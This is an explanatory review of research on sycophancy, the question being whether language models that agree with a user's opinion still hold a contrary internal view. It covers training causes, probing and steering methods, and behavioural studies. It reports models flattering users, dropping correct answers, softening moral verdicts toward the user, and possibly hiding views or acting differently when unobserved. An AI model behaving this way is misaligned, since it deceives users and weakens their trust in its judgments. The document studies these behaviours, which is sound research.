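# Do language models hold a different view internally when they agree with a user's opinion?

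## Agreement with a user's opinion and how a model's internal states are read

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to agree with opinions that their users have stated. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Most of their work concerns questions of fact, where they can use an answer key to check whether a model has given up a correct answer to agree with a wrong one. Agreement is harder to interpret when users ask for a judgment on a matter where informed people disagree.

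A researcher asks a model which of two approaches to a research problem, A or B, is more promising. She gives no hint of her own opinion, and the model rates B above A (its neutral answer). She then writes that she favours A, without giving any argument for it, and the model replies that A is more promising (its user-facing answer). Did the model change its view, hide it, or have no view in the first place?

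If the model's view changed, the change may have been reasonable, since the researcher might know both approaches well and her opinion would then be evidence about them. If the model hid its view, some state inside it still represented B as its own answer while the text endorsed A. Such a state is a contrary internal answer, and someone with access to the model's computations might be able to detect it. If the model had no view, the first answer was an accident of wording and there is no contrary answer to detect. The two replies look the same in all three cases, so researchers have turned to the model's internals.

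### What sycophantic agreement is

Agreement is sycophantic when the model agrees because the user holds the view, not because of the reasons for it. We can't tell this from a single reply to a user who favours A. We have to compare that reply with the model's answer when the user gives no opinion, and preferably also with its reply to a user who favours B, to see whether the model endorses whichever approach the user names. A model that recommends A to everyone may be wrong about A, but it is not sycophantic.

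For factual questions, the comparison is easy to formalise. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) define agreement as genuine when the user's claim is correct and sycophantic when it is incorrect. For example, if a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they would not mistake ignorance for deference. This method can't be applied directly to approaches A and B, because there is no correct answer.

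In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) first give each user claim one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested, and religious or value-based. Their automated grader then decides whether the model should have pushed back, so that a model isn't penalized for agreeing with a true claim. This method doesn't determine whether a model that agreed with a contested claim did so because of the user.

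Praising a user is a separate behaviour from agreeing with them. In the running example, the model could call the researcher's thinking brilliant and still recommend B, or switch to A without a compliment. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured excessive praise separately, as the amount by which a compliment exceeds what the user's contribution deserved. They found it far more often in discussions of moral reasoning than in exact subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, praised excessively in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% of those on chemistry.

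Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Ratings varied widely between experts, most of all for subtle forms of deference towards the user as a person. Agreement with a user's position was less controversial, and the experts' ratings did not differ significantly between verifiable positions and matters of opinion. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that the word implies a human flatterer with something to gain, and suggest "agreeableness bias" for studies that do not measure how people perceive the response. The definition above does not require such a motive, because it concerns only what the agreement depends on.

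### How training can reward agreement

Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches it to predict the next word and produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts with good responses. In preference training, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one people (or another model) preferred, and train the model to produce responses more like the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a reward model, a second model trained to score responses as people would. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.

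If people prefer responses that agree with them, the preference stage will reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 response pairs that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Each feature's effect was modest, shifting the probability of being chosen by at most about 6%, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

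Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a tilt of this kind changes a model's behaviour. In their idealised account, training multiplies the base model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β the strength of training. When β is small, agreement becomes more frequent if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than the others. The size of the shift also scales with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the base model's responses that already agree. This product is about 0.02 at *p* = 0.02 and 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, more than twelve times as large. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with false beliefs, but their theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour. It therefore suggests that, other things equal, training can amplify agreement more on judgment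 questions than on factual questions the base model answers consistently, because the base model's responses to judgment questions are more likely to be split.

It is less clear how strongly real preference data favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. They call this weak and note that the gap is often largest where the user was right. But the gaps were above average on contested moral and interpersonal claims, which come closest to judgment questions, at 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points respectively.

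Most of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed (88.7%) regard preference training as the primary cause of this behaviour. Studies disagree on whether models without that training also show it. An early test based on surveys of researchers' opinions found that base models already tended to agree with users, but a rerun on other base models found almost no such tendency. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) have since tracked three open model families through every stage of training. Their opinion test offers two options, so a model that ignored the user would agree about half the time. The base models agreed in 71% to 72% of cases, rising to 80% to 92% after supervised fine-tuning and 92% to 94% in the finished models. Across three benchmarks, the preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

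*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for one of the same families. When challenged on factual questions it had answered correctly, OLMo 3 7B abandoned its answer in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 32% after DPO. The preference data contained no open examples of sycophantic agreement, but a more sycophantic model had written many of the preferred responses and a less sycophantic one the rejected responses. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases in LLMs?* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that base models generally give in to users much less than tuned ones.

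Part of this conflict comes from measuring two different things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) showed this with thirteen versions of five model families. A sentence such as "I think the answer is B" swayed every base model when it was in the prompt from the start. When the user merely objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often than its base did. The questions were factual, so the result may not hold for opinions, though Yang's opinion test also puts the user's view in the prompt and finds agreement in base models.

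In Yao's experiment, mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that it was the answer. For the running example, a test on opinions therefore needs a control prompt that mentions A without anyone favouring it. Yao and colleagues also distinguish how far a claim pushes the model from how large a lead its original answer had. An answer flips only when the push is at least as large as the lead. A model that switches from B to A may therefore have deferred heavily to the researcher, or it may have barely preferred B.

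### Questions with and without an answer key

Judgment questions, such as whether approach A is more promising than approach B, have no answer key, and informed people disagree on them. Factual questions have a correct answer, though a model may abandon it. Sharma and colleagues show GPT-4 correctly naming China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then switching to India after a user expressed doubt. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tested models on both kinds of question. The models disagreed with plainly false sums when the user gave no opinion, but agreed once the user endorsed them. The first response shows that the model could get the answer right. On judgment questions, the first response shows only what the model says when nobody has expressed an opinion.

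Some questions fall in between. A forecast, such as whether a drug will pass its trial next year, has no answer key until the outcome is known. Researchers can then score the prediction, although a single outcome isn't enough to tell whether 60% was a sensible estimate. Moral cases with near-consensus are also borderline. One benchmark that Yang and colleagues used contains 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers blamed the poster in every case, and the benchmark counts a model as sycophantic if it absolves the poster. The readers' verdict serves as the answer key, but it is still their opinion, and a model that disagrees with it has not made the same kind of mistake as one that says 18 − 12 = 5.

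### How researchers read a model's internal states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the numbers computed in these layers the model's activations.

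The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If it is (2, 1) after one layer and the next layer adds (0, 3), the layer after that receives (2, 4). In real language models, the vector has thousands of entries.

An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. When the model is about to name an approach, a head might take information about A from the position where the researcher wrote that she favours A and add it to the current vector.

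A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activation vector. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results. To test whether a model represents the user's stance, one could record vectors from several hundred conversations in which the user favours A and several hundred in which she favours B, then fit the weights on some of them and test the probe on the rest. A truth probe is trained on true and false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Vennemeyer's 2025 experiments use a simpler method, which subtracts the average vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the difference as the weights. If the positive average is (3, 1) and the negative average is (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so only the first entry affects the score.

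AUROC is the chance that such a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, if three positive cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83.

The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into next-word probabilities, as if no further layers followed. In the running example, it might give B a probability of 60% at a middle layer and A 80% at the last. That pattern would suggest a different internal view, but the computation is still incomplete at a middle layer, and the conversion assumes that the activations there are already in the last layer's format.

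The remaining two methods intervene in the computation. In activation patching, researchers replace activations in one run with those from another to test whether they change the output. For example, they could run the model on the neutral question and again with the user's opinion included, then copy the layer 20 vector from the neutral run into the second run. If the model now answers B instead of A, the copied vector carries something that affects the choice. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations, scaled by a multiplier, to change the model's behaviour. Adding a direction that represents agreement should make the model endorse A more often if the multiplier is positive and less often if it is negative.

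Vennemeyer and colleagues combined several of these methods on arithmetic and simple facts. In the model Qwen3-30B, their directions separated genuine from sycophantic agreement with an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in the early layers and above 0.97 in the middle layers. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement increased agreement with wrong claims and barely changed genuine agreement or praise. However, the two kinds of agreement differ by construction in whether the user's claim is true. The direction may therefore reflect the model's detection of a false claim, which would not apply to questions without a true answer.

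They took the steering step because a high AUROC shows that a probe can decode information from the activations, but not that the model uses that information when it answers. A probe could probably also recover whether the researcher used British or American spelling, which has no bearing on A and B. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found directions for traits such as sycophancy within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, long before the model could serve as an assistant.

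If a probe reads B from the activations while the model endorses A, the model may have arrived at B and overridden it. But the probe could also detect B because the conversation mentions it, or because the model represents what most specialists would say. Patching and steering can establish that this internal state influences the reply, but not whether it represents the model's own answer or someone else's.

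## What it would mean for a model to hold a different view on a matter of judgment

On a factual question, researchers know which internal answer to look for. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, they look for an internal state that represents 6. They also check beforehand that the model knows the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the options in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for knowledge.

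The choice between approaches A and B has no answer key, and the only substitute is the model's own answer to a neutral prompt, which was B. That answer is a weaker reference point because it shows only how the model replied to one prompt. If a state inside the model represents B while the text endorses A, showing that this state is the model's own view requires further argument.

### Four explanations of a changed answer

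One explanation is that the model internally arrives at B again, and later computation overrides it. But the researcher's opinion could also shape the answer from the start, so that no internal state ever represents B as the model's own answer. This would still be sycophancy, because the model would be deferring to her.

Another explanation is legitimate updating. The model's view changes because the researcher's opinion is evidence, so both replies match the view behind them.

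The model may also have had no stable view. Suppose it answers B to 55 of 100 neutral prompts that differ only in wording, and A to the other 45. If it first answered B and was then asked again, it would switch to A about 45% of the time even if the researcher's remark had no effect. A model with a stable view that the two approaches are close would put A's chances at about 45% in every wording, rather than at 20% in one and 90% in another.

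Finally, a state that represents B may represent it as someone else's opinion. To write a useful reply, a model may need to represent what most specialists think, or how a critic of A would object. Models can represent such perspectives separately. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers gave models short stories where a character could be mistaken, and linear probes decoded both the character's belief and the actual state of affairs.

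More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model might slightly prefer B, move part of the way towards A because the researcher is an expert, and move the rest of the way because she is the user.

### When changing the answer is reasonable

Suppose the model gives A a 40% chance of being the better approach and therefore answers B. An expert then endorses A, and experts like her endorse A twice as often when A is better as when B is better. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds on A by this ratio. The odds rise from 2:3 to 4:3, which is a probability of 4/7, or about 57%, so the model now answers A without having deferred to the expert.

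A ratio of two is a modest assumption, because an expert who picks the better of two approaches two times out of three meets it. If the model had started at 20%, the same endorsement would have raised its probability for A only to 33%, and it should still have answered B. The researcher may also favour A because she has spent years on it. If she would endorse A with 90% probability when it is better and 80% when it is worse, the ratio is only 1.125, and the model should move from 40% to about 43%.

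We rarely know what ratio a model ought to use. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid the problem by checking the model against its own estimates. They ask it how likely an outcome *X* is, and how likely a piece of evidence *E* would be if *X* were true and if *X* were false. From these answers they calculate the probability that the model should give *X* once it has seen *E*:

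*P*(*X* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *X*) *P*(*X*) / [*P*(*E* | *X*) *P*(*X*) + *P*(*E* | not *X*) (1 − *P*(*X*))]

They then compare the result with the probability the model states. This comparison needs no answer key, so they could apply it to moral judgments, forecasts of how conversations end, and judgments of what is acceptable in different cultures.

When a model had already moved further than its own estimates justified, adding the user's opinion generally made the error larger. When it had moved too little, the user's opinion pushed it closer to the calculated value. Atwell and colleagues describe the second result as right for the wrong reason. A reply can therefore agree with Bayes' rule and still be partly due to deference.

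Researchers can also try to keep evidence out of the prompt. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure how far a model's expressed support for a claim follows the user's stance. They chose claims on which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, such as that daily social media use raises adolescent anxiety and depression by more than a certain amount. They wrote the prompts to contain no new evidence, and had two AI judges discard any that did. A score of 20 means the model's support moves about a fifth as far as the user's stance, measured in log-odds.

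In conversation, scores for current flagship models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model scored higher, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. These figures are good evidence of deference where the user's opinion carries little information. But a specialist's opinion about two approaches in her own field is evidence even with all arguments removed from the prompt.

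### Attributing the opinion to a third party

For the choice between approaches A and B, a better control keeps the opinion in the prompt and changes who holds it. In one version, the researcher writes that she has worked on both approaches for ten years and favours A. In the other, she writes that a colleague with the same experience favours A and that she has no opinion herself. The two opinions are equally good evidence, so a model that is only updating on evidence should shift toward A by the same amount in both versions. If it is also deferring to the user, it should shift further when the opinion is the researcher's own.

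Suppose the model's probability for A rises from 40% to 57% when the colleague favours A, and to 75% when the researcher does. The rise to 57% could be the model updating on the opinion as evidence. The further rise to 75% depends on who holds the opinion, and it is slightly larger than the first rise on the log-odds scale (0.82 against 0.69).

Atwell and colleagues ran a version of this control. They compared a prompt without opinions, one in which a person with a common first name believed an outcome would occur, and one in which the user believed it. For GPT-4o mini, the named person's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and changing that person to the user added only 0.08 more. For Llama 3.2 3B, the named person's opinion lowered the log-odds by 0.08, and changing that person to the user added 0.62. All the models they report showed a statistically significant extra shift towards the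 user, though most of these models are small and none is recent. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also cites an earlier finding that models agree more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third.

This version of the control has two weaknesses. A first name doesn't indicate expertise, so a model might reasonably give more weight to a user who seems to know the case. The third party's opinion may also hint at the user's own, as Atwell and colleagues expected, because the user chose to mention it and mentioned no one who disagreed. Deference to the user would then shift the answer in both versions, and the comparison would underestimate that deference. The researcher can reduce this problem by having the user say that she has no opinion or that she disagrees with the third party.

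In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic factual multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the user endorsed it than when a friend or stranger did, and far more often still when the sentence cited an expert, a textbook or several independent sources. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

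Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy occurs when a generally useful process gives the user's word too much weight. Their results fit that account well, and also show why the third-party version needs to match the colleague's expertise to the researcher's. If the colleague were a famous professor and the researcher said nothing about herself, the colleague's opinion could move the model further than hers, even if the model was deferring to her.

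A model that adopts whatever option the prompt mentions would also move equally in both versions, so equal movement doesn't prove that the model is updating sensibly. The control prompt that Yao's results call for would identify such a model, because it mentions A without anyone favouring it. A fuller test would also vary both people's expertise, since a model should update more the more expert the person is. The evidence on whether models do this conflicts. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and that the rate barely changed when users described themselves as advanced rather than as beginners (within 4.4% for any given model). Those models may have responded to other people's credentials while ignoring the user's, or newer models may be more sensitive to expertise.

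The two versions also need the same tone. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found sycophantic agreement in 93% of cases with a casual prompt, 5% with a neutral one and 2% with an expert framing. A chatty message from the researcher and a formal report of her colleague's opinion could therefore produce different answers because of their tone rather than because of who holds the opinion.

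A model that hides its view to please the user might answer differently when the user can't see the reply. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood the difference. This is evidence against models hiding their views to please a particular reader, but training could still have made them override their views out of habit. The researchers also told the models in both cases that only correctness would affect the score, which may have removed any incentive to please.

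The third-party control can show that a model gives extra weight to the user, but not whether the model still holds B internally. That requires internal evidence, and the internal components for deference and updating partly overlap. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights (numbers that a model learns in training) to zero. They had selected these weights only for their role in sycophantic answers. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also responded less to experts and reference works, even when these were right. Selecting weights from examples with reliable sources and no user opinion recovered about a third of the same 1,000, compared with 70% to 85% for repeating the original selection on fresh examples.

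A component that increases agreement with the user may therefore be part of how the model takes in information, rather than a way of overriding its own view. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives a similar warning about attempts to reduce sycophancy, although its steering experiments are preliminary. It is unclear how far this applies to questions of judgment, since Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the mechanism also drives overly positive feedback or the validation of users' moral views.

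### When an internal state counts as the model's view

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the truth. It should be coherent, which includes giving the same result when a sentence is reworded and opposite results for a claim and its negation. It should be uniform, meaning that one method can read it across different subjects. The model should also use it to produce its output.

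Accuracy is the only criterion that can't be applied to judgment questions. Herrmann and Levinstein say that contested claims, such as "humans have free will" or "string theory is the right account of quantum gravity", can't serve as test items, even though we would like to know what a model thinks about them. For a choice between approaches A and B, agreement with the model's neutral answer, the one it gives when no one's opinion is in the prompt, has to replace accuracy. Across many such pairs, the internal state should predict which approach the model prefers in its neutral answer.

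The remaining requirements carry over more directly. The reading should be the same for "A is more promising than B" and "B is less promising than A". This consistency is hard to achieve. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to the test set of an earlier truth probe, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

The state should also fit the model's answers to related questions. If it represents B as more promising, the model should tend to recommend B to a new student and expect more from a grant spent on it, other things being equal. Researchers can test whether the model uses the state by altering it and seeing whether these answers change along with the main one. If only the choice between the words "A" and "B" changes, the state may control the wording of the reply rather than represent a judgment about research.

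A representation of someone else's view could still meet all these requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "believed by most Westerners" coincides with truth on most usable test sets and is about as coherent as truth. Similarly, a representation of a typical specialist's opinion on A and B could match the model's neutral answer and remain stable when the question is reworded. The model might even use that representation when it replies.

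One way to tell a model's own view from its prediction of other people's opinions is to choose questions where the two differ. Suppose the model prefers B when asked neutrally but predicts that most specialists prefer A. An internal state that represents B then doesn't represent the specialists' opinion. Researchers would repeat the test for the general public and for a likely critic of the user's approach, because probes trained without labels can pick up the opinion of a person mentioned in the text. If a model's neutral answers never differ from what it predicts specialists would say, it may make little sense to ask which of the two a state represents.

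Context can also distort a probe's reading. Schouten and colleagues trained probes to measure whether four older models represented a statement as true, then put other text before the statement. The readings responded to relevant premises, as they should, but often also to unrelated sentences and random characters. So if a probe's reading moves towards A after the researcher states her opinion, the model's view may not have changed.

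Some critics reject attributing beliefs to language models at all. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track the truth in some areas because that helps us reproduce. A model could similarly track truth because doing so improves its predictions. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there may be no state in current models that meets their requirements.

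Other accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. On an interpretationist account, a system has certain beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest.

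It did for the most capable models. The predictions ranked answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons for these models, but did much worse for weaker ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also compared stated probabilities with decisions, using medical cases. The decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked, although the gap was small for the strongest models. Both studies concern unknown facts, but the same approach could apply to A and B. If a model praised A to the researcher and then consistently gave B more computing time, its actions would be a reason to think it preferred B.

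It is also unclear who would hold such a view. Philosophers have proposed the underlying model, a single conversation, or the character that the model plays in a conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs can change as it reasons through a case, so they think attributing beliefs to an individual conversation is sometimes useful. In the running example, the neutral answer and the endorsement of A come from different conversations. If each conversation has its own view, the neutral answer isn't a view that the model later hides. To show that the model has a contrary internal answer, researchers would have to find B represented in the same conversation where the model endorses A.

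### Whether models have stable views on questions of value

Smolin and Wilder cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which models took contradictory actions when researchers presented the same problem in different ways. They find that such effects are much rarer in the most capable models, but their cases have true answers. Signs of instability are clearer on questions of value. For example, some models tell each side of the same conflict that it is in the right.

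*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated positions before and after exposure to other views. One experiment used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. After debating another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. In another experiment, models answered 51 political questions before and after reading long texts by political and historical figures. Grok 4 changed its position in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. When models did their own research on the web, the shifts were smaller, between 1.7% and 10.8%.

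Some of this may have been legitimate updating, since debates and political books contain arguments. But GPT-5 changed its position about as often whatever technique its opponent used. It did so in 72.7% of cases when the opponent relied on information, 65.7% when it appealed to empathy and 64.4% when it cited the views of prominent people. If GPT-5 had been weighing reasons, we would expect larger differences, unless the opponent gave much the same arguments each time.

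Geng and colleagues also tested whether models acted on their new positions by having them choose between actions or software tools that implied different sides. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choices in 40% of cases, considerably more often than it changed its stated position. Such a mismatch would make it hard to say which view is the model's own.

These figures probably overstate how unstable models' views are in general, because Geng and colleagues chose topics on which different models often disagree. The figures also vary widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet kept its stated position in nearly three quarters of cases after ten rounds of information-based persuasion from another model, so at least some of its neutral answers were stable enough to compare with what it tells a user.

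## What models say when asked the same judgment separately

One way to look for a hidden view is to ask a model for the same judgment in two settings and compare the answers. This doesn't require access to the model's activations, so it also works for commercial models. In an early example from 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked chat assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. Comments on the same text became more positive when the user said she really liked it and more negative when she said she disliked it.

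The user's remark clearly affected the feedback. But a reader's opinion is also some evidence, though weak, of a poem's quality, so we can't tell from this result which of the four explanations for a changed answer applies. Later studies have narrowed the possibilities by varying the setting.

### Judging a stranger and judging the user

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from the Reddit forum where readers judge who was at fault in a conflict, and 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. Such posts rarely have a single correct judgment. For what they call an independent evaluation, they asked the model to comment on "the narrator's actions" in a post, or on an opinion that an anonymous user had posted online. They worded this request five ways and took the majority verdict. For a user-facing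 response, they sent the post alone, as if the user had written it. GPT-4.1 then labelled the verdict in each response, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone he had disliked in college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors during deliberations. A model called his actions highly unethical and potentially illegal when it evaluated the juror as the post's narrator, but when the juror was the user, it suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

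All seven models softened their judgments in this way. When the poster was the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld criticism in 27.7% of the cases where it had independently judged the poster to be in the wrong. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 46.3% of its own cases. Shifts in the other direction were rare. GPT-5 dropped about 58 of its 143 critical verdicts but turned only 2 of its 57 favourable ones into criticism. If its verdicts had varied at random, we would expect many more shifts against the user.

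On the unpopular opinions, the models moved part of the way toward agreement or stopped taking a position. They seldom went from disagreement to agreement. Llama replaced 46.8% of its disagreements with partial agreement and 39.5% of its partial agreements with full agreement. GPT-5 took no stance in 23.5% of the cases where it had partly agreed and 17.6% of those where it had disagreed. It sometimes asked questions that redirected the conversation, while other models restated the user's opinion or discussed only its least contested part.

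A model that avoids giving a verdict has not endorsed a different one. In the running example, it might tell the researcher that both approaches have merits, although it rated B higher when she gave no opinion. It could still represent B as the better approach while writing this, or it could have produced the vague reply without comparing the two.

The comparison is also confounded because the independent prompt asks for an evaluation and the user-facing prompt doesn't. On the moral posts, any response that doesn't imply the user acted wrongly counts as favourable, so a model that offered sympathy because it wasn't asked for a verdict counts as having withdrawn its criticism.

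A second experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem. They sent the post alone in both conditions, but in one they told the model how the user had been feeling lately. The share of critical verdicts that the models withheld rose by a further 12.9 percentage points on average when the user had been lonely, and by 10.3 points when she had been distressed. Loneliness is hardly evidence about whether someone behaved badly, so the increase is unlikely to reflect legitimate updating. Joy also raised the share, by 7.8 points, so mentioning any personal detail about the user may account for part of the effect.

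### Both sides of the same conflict

Another design presents each side of a dispute as the user's own. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts from the same forum, all of them posts where readers had sided with the poster. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view, then asked eleven models to say only whether the writer of each version was in the wrong. A model that judges the conflict itself should clear one writer and blame the other. On average, the models cleared both writers in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

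Deference would produce this pattern. A model might judge that the daughter was right in a family argument and still clear the mother when she is the user. But a model with no view of the conflict would also produce it. If a model cleared 70% of all writers at random, it would clear both sides in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7). The two versions also differ in content. A narrator may play down her own worst behaviour, so a careful human judge who heard only one version at a time might also clear both.

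Cheng and colleagues ran another test that helps separate these explanations, though they meant it as a way to reduce sycophancy. They rewrote the posts in the third person, so the user was no longer the person in the story. If the models had been deferring to the user, they should have cleared both sides less often after the change. The rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and it rose from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B.

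The tone of longer replies changed much more. Llama 3.3 70B offered emotional validation to both sides in 57% of pairs originally, but in only 4% when the stories were in the third person. For these three models, sympathy depended on who was speaking, while the verdict depended mostly on how the story was told. This counts against a hidden judgment of the conflict and suggests that the models are either lenient in general or form a new view from each version of the story. Models that rarely clear both sides may behave differently.

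This seems to conflict with the Reddit results above, where changing who was being judged had a large effect. The answer format may explain the difference. Cheng's models had to give a one-word verdict, whereas Li's could reply without giving one. Much of the shift that Li and colleagues measured may therefore come from models omitting verdicts rather than reversing them.

Likewise, a model that endorses whichever of approaches A and B the user favours has departed from a stable view only if it consistently picks the same approach when the user states no preference.

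### Direct questions and debates

People who care about an issue often argue for their view instead of asking for the model's. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, compared these two situations on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, free will, vaccine safety and pension reform. In five-turn conversations with 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. This simulated user repeatedly asked for the model's opinion in direct mode and only argued in debate mode. Another model then read the transcript and classified which side the final reply supported.

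A model counted as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with the supporter when talking to the supporter and with the opponent when talking to the opponent. By this measure, Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 34.2% of topics in direct mode and 94.7% in debate mode. The median across models rose from 50.0% to 78.9%, a factor of about 1.6, although the paper's abstract gives two to three. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, which rose only from 5.3% to 7.9%, and Kimi K2, which fell from 31.6% to 23.7%.

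Nogueira and colleagues conclude that most models that seem to hold opinions under direct questioning give them up in a debate. For Llama 4 Maverick, this describes only a small part of the increase in sycophancy, most of which came from topics on which it had no consistent position. Under direct questioning, it leaned the same way with different users on only 8 of the 38 topics, showed no clear pattern on 14, and refused to answer on 3.

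They also tested whether a model is harder to persuade when it already has a position. On some topics, the model had taken a side when it debated an undecided user. When Claude Opus 4.6 then played a user arguing the opposite, the model changed sides in 71.0% of 200 conversations. On topics where the model had stayed neutral, it adopted the user's side in 83.6% of conversations. With a weaker model playing the user, the rates were 58.6% and 77.3%. Models that already had a position were therefore somewhat harder to persuade, and better arguments changed their positions more often. We would expect this if some of the changes were legitimate updating. But the weaker debater still changed most positions, and a model that followed only the arguments would not usually end up on whichever side the user happened to take.

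The design provides limited evidence about hidden views for two reasons. The supporter and the opponent also stated their opinions in direct mode, so neither mode gives a neutral answer for those two users. In debate mode, the judging model assessed whether the assistant conceded or resisted, but an assistant can concede that an argument is strong without accepting its conclusion. Asking the assistant for its view after the debate, in a reply its opponent won't see, could help show whether it accepted the conclusion.

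### Private answers in group discussions

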